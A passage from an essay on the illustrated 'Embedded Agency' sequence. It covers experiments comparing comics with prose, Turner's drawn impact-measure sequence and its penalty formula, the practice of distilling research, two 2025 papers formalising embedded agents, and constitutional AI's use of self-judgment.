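The threads show that someone can use the vocabulary fluently for years and still disagree with other readers about what it refers to. We can't tell from them how common such misreadings are, because they involve only a few readers, and confused readers are more likely to post.

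### Comics and prose in controlled studies

Comments can't show whether the drawings made a difference, since nobody knows how the same readers would have done with plain text. Experiments on other material offer some guidance, and perhaps the closest is in *Fin-tastic Fish Science*, by Wayne, Kaller and colleagues (2024). They randomly assigned non-biology majors taking introductory biology at Louisiana State University to read a research article about the effects of social defeat on the brains of fish, a short news-style summary of it, a comic book on the same science, or nothing. In all, 244 students answered the same 14 questions about the content both before and after.

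The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved:

$$g=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{\text{maximum score}-\text{score before}}$$

A student who went from 6 correct answers to 10 would have a gain of $(10-6)/(14-6)=0.5$. The averages were as follows.

| Group | Students | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Comic | 55 | 0.45 |
| Research article | 53 | 0.42 |
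| Summary | 68 | 0.19 |
| Nothing to read | 68 | −0.08 |

Students who read the comic or the article learned significantly more than those who read nothing. The three reading groups did not differ significantly. The comic and article groups differed by only 0.03, but scores varied so much within the groups that the true difference could be about 0.2 in either direction. The comic's clearer advantage was that people finished it. They also tended to report shorter reading times than article readers. Most of the shifts in attitudes towards science were not significant. The lead researcher had written and drawn the comic.

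Rasamimanana, Mizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Is Comprehension in Comics More Effective Than in Traditional Texts*, found a similar pattern with fiction. Forty students at Aix-Marseille University each read the opening of one novel as prose and the opening of another as a comic. A linguist had checked that both formats contained the information needed for the questions. The students scored 43.9% after comics and 42.5% after prose, and the data were between five and six times as likely if the format made no difference to comprehension as if it did. They read the comics in 157 seconds on average and the prose in 340, though the comics had only about a third as many words.

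Saving time has some value for a reader deciding whether to start on an unfamiliar research agenda. But the students could not turn back to an earlier page, which readers rarely need to do with a story and probably need to do with the proof that makes an agent take the $5. Pictures can also replace a description of a street far more easily than a step in a proof.

Comics have done better in other studies, though these compared them with different formats. In *Comparing effectiveness and engagement of data comics and infographics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) reported better understanding and recall with comics that present data than with infographics. In *Data Comics for Education*, Shan, Echeverria and colleagues (2026) asked 60 university students questions about climate data, and the students did better with comics than with conventional charts. These results are relevant to the Goodhart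 graphs, where a sequence of drawings can take the reader through a chart one step at a time. They don't show that comics work better than well-written prose.

The effect may also depend on the reader. In a Taiwanese experiment with 697 tenth-graders, average students learned more from a science comic than from a text booklet, while the strongest students learned more from the booklet. The weakest learned little from either because they lacked background knowledge. Many people who read about Löb's theorem for pleasure are probably closer to the strongest group, which would fit with some of them preferring the text version.

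Pictures can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. In *Uninformative Photos Can Increase People's Perceived Knowledge of Complicated Processes*, Cardwell, Lindsay and colleagues (2017) asked people how well they understood processes such as how rainbows form. Before some of the questions, they showed a photo that didn't explain the process, such as a picture of a rainbow. Across the first five experiments, the photos slightly raised people's ratings of their own understanding, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a sixth experiment, the researchers used photos that had not led a separate group to write deeper explanations, and these still raised ratings, though by less.

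A graph of two quantities drifting apart is informative, and the effect of uninformative photos is probably too small to explain the enthusiasm in the reviews. But a drawing of a robot with gears in its head, next to a theorem about provability, is closer to an uninformative photo, so a reader's feeling of having understood that page is weak evidence that they did.

### What a fair test would measure

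The drawn and text versions of Embedded Agency differ in content as well as format, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the drawings. A better test would give one group of newcomers the drawn posts, a second group the same words in type with the pictures in place, and a third group the typed words alone, with small changes wherever a sentence refers to a picture. The pictures helped if the second group did better than the third, and the handwriting made no difference if the first two groups did equally well.

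Readers would first rate their own understanding and then answer questions that the sequence doesn't answer. For example, they would say which kind of Goodhart effect occurs when someone holds a lighter under a thermometer to warm up a room (causal). They would also look at a new program that searches for proofs about two doors and work out whether a spurious proof could mislead it. Other questions come from the comment threads, such as whether a program with no body faces Emmy's problems and whether training it on a fixed set of data would make them go away.

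Graders who don't know which version a reader saw should mark the answers, and a second test some weeks later would show what readers remembered. The researchers should also record how long readers took and whether they finished. They should give no marks for agreeing with MIRI, because Shah, who disagrees, would then score badly however well he understood the sequence.

The test would need about 175 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. Groups of around 60, like those in the fish study, would give the same chance only if the difference were at least about half a standard deviation. Three groups of 175 would require more than 500 people, roughly nine times as many as voted in LessWrong's review.

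## What later writers and researchers took from it

Some writers have probably copied the hand-drawn format of Embedded Agency to explain other subjects, and some researchers have probably taken up its idea of an embedded agent without seeing the drawings. The evidence is much better for some of these links than for others.

### Turner's drawn sequence

The closest successor in format is Alex Turner's *Reframing Impact* (2019), a largely hand-drawn sequence about how to keep a powerful AI system from doing great harm when its goal is slightly wrong. Filan (2021) describes Turner as a graduate student at Oregon State University who studied AI agents through the range of goals they can achieve. In the sequence, Turner argues that an event is a big deal when it changes how well someone can get what they want. Jumbling up stars that nobody will ever reach is therefore not a big deal, even though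 the physical change is enormous.

Turner proposes penalising an AI system for changing its own power. A later post in the sequence, *Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), turns this into a formula for the reward an agent gets when it takes action $a$ in state $s$. In simplified form, it is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\bigl|Q_{\text{aux}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{aux}}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $Q_{\text{aux}}$ is how well the agent could later achieve some unrelated goal, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In one test, the simulated agent's quickest route pushes a box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. This changes what the agent could achieve later, so the penalty makes the agent take a longer route. Turner picked the unrelated goals at random, and five were enough for very good results in these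 small worlds.

Turner drew the posts that introduce the concepts and typed the one with the formula and the experiments. That division seems sensible, since something like Löb's theorem is hard to explain in a drawing. The typed post still has many pictures, which one reviewer found central to understanding it. The reviewer also thought every formula should have its parts labeled, as the one in this post did.

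Turner had already tried to explain impact in a 2018 post. He wrote that he had spent much of the following year thinking about its "pedagogical mistakes" and was writing the new sequence to fix them. That doesn't explain why he chose to draw. A reviewer of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's drawn talk from early 2018, credited it with first showing them the value of this style. The reviewer may have been Turner, but this is unconfirmed, so Demski's influence on Turner's drawings is only plausible.

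Readers connected Turner's illustrations with Embedded Agency. Under Turner's opening post, one reader wished that more technical posts had illustrations like these, and someone asked whether they had read Embedded Agency. The reader had already read both it and the talk.

Turner's sequence also has exercises, some of them timed, while Embedded Agency has none. Turner used to believe that impact depends on how much the identities of objects change, as when a vase becomes a red vase, and one exercise gives readers three minutes to find cases where this rule gives the wrong answer. One reviewer said such questions pushed them to try to solve the open problem themselves. The moderator who promoted the sequence on LessWrong liked the illustrations, but also praised it for making him think about the problems instead of just telling him the solutions. So the praise for Turner's sequence is no better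 than the praise for Embedded Agency at showing what effect the drawings had on their own.

### The same costs again

The format caused Turner and his readers much the same trouble as before. A commenter on the opening post of *Reframing Impact* worried that drawings were less accessible than text. Turner replied that he planned to publish a full text version at the end, but later added that he hadn't done it yet.

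A reader eventually typed out one of the drawn posts so that people could quote it. Turner had used color to mark groups of related ideas, and had crossed out the things a well-behaved paperclip-making agent would not do, such as copying itself. The transcriber could not reproduce the colors or the crossings-out, so they listed the colored words separately and wrote "(No.)" after each crossed-out item. Turner thanked them and explained that he had meant to keep a text version, but he had made many of his final edits directly in the images, and the sequence had already taken "an incredible amount of time".

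Color caused a smaller problem in the opening post, where a reader mistook the second-pinkest marble in a diagram for the pinkest. Turner conceded that people can distinguish only a limited number of shades of pink.

Drawn posts can also become unreadable when their images are lost. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* reported that many of its images had become broken links. Almost all of the post's words were in those pictures, whereas a typed post usually still makes some sense without its pictures.

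Turner's website now has text descriptions of the drawings. They transcribe the handwriting and describe the rest, down to a box-headed robot surrounded by red tripwires. This makes the posts searchable and lets blind readers use them. The site also has a typed warning above the post on experiments, because Turner now thinks it is a serious misconception to treat rewards as a way of specifying an AI system's goals, as he once did.

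### Explaining as a separate job

The case for putting this much effort into explanation predates the sequence. In a 2017 essay, Chris Olah and Shan Carter used the term "research debt" for the work that piles up for readers when researchers publish ideas without explaining them well. Distillation removes this debt. An explanation that takes 200 hours to write and saves each reader one hour has saved as much time as it took once 200 people have read it. Olah and Carter suggested that researchers may neglect distillation partly because they want their results to look difficult.

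Embedded Agency fits the description, since Garrabrant called it a refactoring of problems MIRI already had. But there is no evidence that the essay prompted it, so this is only a resemblance.

*Three Kinds of Research Documents*, a short post from 2019, distinguishes exploration, explanation and academic writing. Exploration means writing an idea down for the first time, however hard the result is to read. Explanation makes existing ideas accessible, and the post gives Embedded Agency as an example, noting that much of its content came from earlier, more fragmented work. Academic writing aims for rigor and has to fit into an existing literature. The post's author had little confidence in the scheme, and one commenter thought a good document should do all three jobs.

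The scheme does help in deciding when to illustrate research. The post's example of exploration is the work of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose many posts were original and often confusing. According to the post, he could have written only a fraction as many if he had made them all readable. A researcher who illustrated every new idea would also produce less, and would have to redraw the pictures whenever the idea changed. Demski and Garrabrant already had years of MIRI's work to build on when they started.

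Another commenter asked where to put the short technical report behind Demski's drawn talk. The report does little to help a newcomer, but it contains more detail than the drawings. Readers who want to check the result need the report, so the drawings can't replace it.

### Why drawn explainers stayed rare

Current advice to AI researchers also treats pictures as important, but recommends using them differently from the Embedded Agency sequence. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, mostly on how neural networks work inside, recommends reducing a project to one to three specific claims supported by strong evidence. He suggests spending about equal time on the figures, the abstract, the introduction, and everything else combined. He thinks a good opening figure can be a diagram that gives people a rough idea of the whole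 paper and would catch their eye on social media.

Nanda's advice is for people who have a result to report, and Embedded Agency would make a poor paper by his standard. It has dozens of ideas and no experiments, and Nanda warns against a "grab-bag of unconnected ideas", nearly the phrase that one sympathetic reader used for the sequence. Demski and Garrabrant were trying to get readers to see a set of problems, which a diagram at the top of a paper could not have done. Nanda acknowledges that there are reasonable objections to the academic paper as a format but does not discuss them.

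The reader who had wanted more illustrated posts commented under Turner's opening post that they hoped "this trend takes off", but it doesn't seem to have. A post called "Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated" appeared in February 2020, and the reviewer who liked Turner's labelled formula wrote of a "tradition of AI alignment comics". Nobody seems to have counted such posts, but Demski and Turner account for most of the known examples. The most likely reason is the one Turner gave when he explained why there was no text version. Drawing a long argument takes a lot of time, and few researchers can both draw and do the mathematics.

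### Two papers from 2025

The idea of embedded agency has spread further than the illustrated format. LessWrong now has a topic named after it, where the sequence counts as the canonical explanation. Two papers from 2025 treat the problem mathematically. Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI the sequence contrasts with embedded agents, co-wrote both.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies what may be the simplest way to embed AIXI. The original AIXI takes its own actions as given and predicts what the environment will send back. The paper's version, joint AIXI, predicts the entire history, including its own actions, as though a single process had produced it. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail but had not proved it.

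The results for joint AIXI are mixed. In a world that simply repeats the agent's action back as its reward, 1 earns 1 and 0 earns 0. A person would notice this pattern almost at once, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the rewards it actually receives shrinks towards zero as the sequence goes on. For the original AIXI, this probability never falls below a fixed positive number. However, these sequences are uncomputable and the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, so joint AIXI might never choose them itself. Joint AIXI can also learn any deterministic environment of the kind they consider if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Whether something similar works in a world with chance events is an open question.

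Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, as the sequence does with Alexei, but they say the comparison is often made and never cite Demski and Garrabrant. They do cite Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2012 paper "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence", so the word "embedded" was in use for this problem six years before the sequence. Some indirect influence is plausible, but their paper could also have come out of Hutter's own line of research.

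*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Google, cites Demski and Garrabrant for the "conceptual shift towards embedded agency". The paper starts from a practical problem with AI agents that learn alongside other agents. Each has to predict the others while they are predicting it, much as Emmy does when she plays rock-paper-scissors. An agent that leaves itself out of its model of the world can't do this properly, so the paper's agents predict their own actions along with everything else.

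This changes how the agents choose. Suppose two copies of an AI system play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. (The payoffs are for illustration and do not come from the paper.) Standard game theory recommends defecting, which pays more whatever the other copy does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice. If it thinks the two will match with probability $p$, its expected payoffs are

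$$\text{cooperate: } 2p \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } p+3(1-p)=3-2p$$

Cooperating is better whenever $p$ is above 0.75, and $p$ is close to 1 for exact copies. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents settle into a state where each does about as well as it can given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. The proof requires each agent's hypotheses to include the true universe, a condition Emmy can't meet.

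Meulemans and colleagues address it with reflective oracles, which MIRI researchers had worked out by 2015. But the resulting agents are idealized. Wyeth and Hutter, who think highly of an earlier version of AIXI built on these oracles, call its need for unlimited computation its main serious limitation. The new theory therefore makes progress on agents that have to predict each other, but much less on how an agent can reason about a world too large for it to model in full.

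Meulemans and colleagues took their statement of the problem from Embedded Agency and most of their mathematics from AIXI, older game theory and MIRI's earlier papers. Their citation is dated 2019, the year of the plain academic version, so the drawings may not have influenced them.

Garrabrant kept working on the boundary between agent and world. In 2020 he introduced Cartesian frames, in which a set $A$ of things an agent might do and a set $E$ of ways its environment might be combine to give a possible world:

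$$A\times E\to W$$

If someone may or may not carry an umbrella and it may or may not rain, there are four possible worlds. In this formalism, a theorist can divide those worlds between agent and environment in different ways and compare the results, whereas AIXI's boundary is fixed in advance. The formalism gives Emmy a way to describe the boundary between herself and her environment, but not a way to decide what to do.

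### Did the framing mislead people?

Since the sequence appeared, developers have had considerable success with training methods that rely on AI systems' judgments of their own behavior, and they did not have to get around Löb's theorem first. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. A model also chooses the better of two answers, and its choices guide further training. Emmy's trouble reasoning about herself could easily lead a reader to conclude that AI systems would be bad at such judgments, and that someone would have to solve the theory before they could make them safely.

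Embedded Agency never predicted that training methods would fail if they used a language model to mark answers. Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, but a language model marking an answer only estimates whether the answer meets a written standard. It can be useful while being wrong fairly often. People judge their own work in the same informal way. The sequence calls for a theory of why such judgment works and when it stops working, and a successful training method doesn't supply one.

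The later work also suggests where such a theory might be useful. Meulemans and colleagues point out that current AI agents built on large pretrained models already predict actions and observations together, which makes them more like Emmy than AIXI. They also give AI systems built from the same base model as an example of agents that behave alike because of their common origin. If so, a model that marks its own answers will probably share some of the blind spots that produced them. Its approval is then weaker evidence than an independent judge's, and it would help to know by how much.

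This reply defends the sequence better than it defends people who thought the theory had to come before any useful self-correction, because the success of these methods is evidence against their view. Garrabrant did not claim this, but by leaving AI safety out of the main posts, he made it easy to read that view into them.
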